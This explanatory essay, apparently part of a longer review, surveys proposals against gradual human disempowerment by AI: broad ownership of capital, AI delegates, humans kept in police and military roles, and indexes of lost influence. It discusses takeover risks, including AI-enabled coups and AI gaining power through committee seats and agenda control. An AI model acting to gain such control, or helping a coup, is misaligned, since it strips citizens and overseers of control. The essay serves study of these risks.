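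Another reply is to act early and make the protection hard to undo, as *Position* recommends for taxes. Drago and Laine suggest that constitutions require governments to meet basic needs. Alaska's experience supports this, but a constitution works only if officials obey the judges, and the people who would once have made them do so may no longer be needed either.

People could also avoid depending on a single payer by holding some shares in their own names and others through pension funds, cooperatives and cities. A government would then have to break many promises at once to impoverish them, and would find it harder to punish one group of opponents quietly. The burden-shifting objection is therefore strongest against an allowance that parliament sets each year. It is weaker against property spread among many owners, but still applies because someone has to enforce property rights.

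### Faster parliaments and AI delegates

If people are going to rely more on their votes, democratic processes need to work better. Kulveit and colleagues call for making them faster, more representative and more robust. Speed matters, according to Drago and Laine, because a president with AI advisers might draft and carry out a policy in a day while courts and legislatures still took months to respond, and by then the policy might be impossible to reverse.

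Some democratic reforms have been tried without AI. In 2016, Ireland chose 99 citizens roughly at random to discuss abortion and other questions. They recommended changing the constitution, and 66 per cent of voters agreed in a referendum two years later. France brought together 150 citizens to propose climate policies. President Macron promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but he rejected some and his government weakened others. The Irish assembly had more effect largely because a binding vote followed it.

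AI could allow many more people to take part in public deliberation. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that drafts statements a group can agree on, and tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, according to a 2024 paper in *Science*. The advantage is modest, but the system is much cheaper than a trained mediator. It also gives whoever runs it some power over what the group appears to want.

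Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that represent their interests faithfully and keep up with events that move too fast for them. A tenant's delegate could read a 2,000-page housing bill overnight, find the clause that weakens her protection from eviction and help her organise with neighbours who would also be affected. Drago and Laine also want AI to track which companies lobbied for a bill and what they wanted changed.

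AI delegates could survive competition between countries, because a country might govern itself better with them. But they don't give people anything new to withhold. They make votes better informed and campaigns easier to organise, but both still depend on officials respecting the result. If every citizen's delegate sent the government ten letters a day, officials would need AI to read them, and most public debate could become an exchange between machines. The delegates would also have to be loyal, and people would need to know that the government hadn't kept much better ones for itself.

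### Police and soldiers who can refuse

Limits on automating the use of force address the danger to votes more directly. As long as a government needs people to arrest protesters or guard a parliament, those people can refuse. In November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill suspects in extreme cases. They reversed the decision a week later, after protests. People would have controlled the robots, so this was a much smaller step than replacing police officers, but it shows that voters can stop such changes while they are still unusual.

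Such limits are hard to combine with military competition, since a country that kept slow human crews might lose a war to one that didn't. A government could automate missile defence and still require people for arrests, crowd control and guarding public buildings, where it doesn't have to match a foreign rival's speed. But an army built to fight abroad can also turn on its own capital. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson and two colleagues therefore recommend that military AI systems refuse to help with a coup and that no small group be able to change their instructions in secret.

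These limits have an unusual advantage, because a government that wants to revoke them has to replace armed people who may not want to go. But it could stop recruiting and replace them gradually, and the protection would weaken as the remaining human units shrank.

The proposals therefore differ a good deal in what they protect:

| Proposal | Survives competition? | Leverage or income? | How easily could it be revoked? |
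|---|---|---|---|
| AI that complements workers | Only until full automation is cheaper | Both | Very easily, as employers can switch |
| Required human decision-makers | Better in courts than in export industries | Leverage, mostly for those who decide | By changing the law |
| Taxes on AI use | Poorly without international agreement | Some of both, for a while | Easily |
| Basic income | Fairly well, if rivals tax AI too | Income | In any budget, or through inflation |
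| Broad ownership of capital or compute | Fairly well | Income, with leverage if owners have real control | With more difficulty |
| Faster democracy and AI delegates | Well | More effective votes, but no new leverage | Easily, by whoever runs the systems |
| Human police and soldiers | Well at home, poorly in war | Strong leverage | With difficulty at first |

A country could combine several of these proposals. Shares would give people an income, and human police officers would make it harder for anyone to take the shares away.

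### Measuring the loss

People could lose influence so slowly that no single year would seem alarming. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to track labour's share of income, the share of important company decisions that AI makes, how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

Stiefenhofer proposes a simple index of human economic power, the share of all income from work that goes to people:

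P = human labour income / (human labour income + AI labour income)

If people earned $100 billion from their work and AI systems earned $900 billion, P would be 10 per cent. But P doesn't account for ownership. It could be close to zero even if people owned every machine and received all of its earnings. In a slave economy without AI, P would be 100 per cent as long as the slaves received even a tiny income.

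*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes a similar index for culture. The index is a weighted average of four scores: how much popular culture people make, how far people rather than algorithms decide what others see, how much people interact with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse AI's output is. Each country sets its own weights. Suppose a country scores 0.3, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8. With equal weights, its index is 0.5. If the government reduces the weight on the second score to a tenth and divides the rest equally, the index rises to 0.58 although nothing in the country has changed. An average can also hide the most serious problem, which here is that algorithms choose almost everything people see.

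Moon and Boudreaux measure power over decisions by asking which groups could settle a question on their own. On a committee of five officials that decides by majority, any three members can do so, which makes ten possible groups of three, all entirely human. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten is entirely human. If they take three, people can no longer win without an AI's vote, and the AI systems can win without any person's. Replacing the third official therefore matters more than replacing the first, even though each replacement reduces the number of human members by one.

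AI can also gain influence without a seat on a committee, for example by choosing which options reach it. Moon and Boudreaux include this in their model as agenda control, which would be much harder to observe in a real ministry than the number of officials. Their model also has an end point at which a single group can decide everything. That group could be one human dictator, so researchers have to record who is in it.

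Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Deger Turan, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and runs the forecasting site Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. It doesn't seem to have appeared yet, as none of the three indexes Metaculus lists has that name. The closest is an AI Diffusion Index, which uses 21 questions to forecast how quickly society will adopt AI by 2030. A separate website, *Tracking AI Influence*, collects indicators and news about gradual disempowerment.

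AI adoption is a poor measure of human influence. As *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, programmers who use AI to write all their code haven't necessarily lost any power, and many would say they had gained some. The essay suggests also interviewing people who use AI. *Who's in Charge?* grades conversations, which partly separates helpful uses from harmful ones, but only for individual users.

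Duvenaud is also helping to train language models on text from before a chosen date, such as 1930. Researchers can ask such a model to predict later headlines, check its predictions against what happened, and then use the same method to forecast the future. He hopes this will help governments compare what would happen under different policies. Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is difficult, and a method that worked for the 1930s might fail if AI speeds up historical change.

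The most direct way to measure disempowerment would be to repeat Gilens and Page's comparison of what the public wants with what governments do. If policy followed majority opinion less as AI took over more work, that would be much better evidence of disempowerment than any figure for AI use. But their study needed two decades of policy decisions, and a repeat that took as long might come too late.
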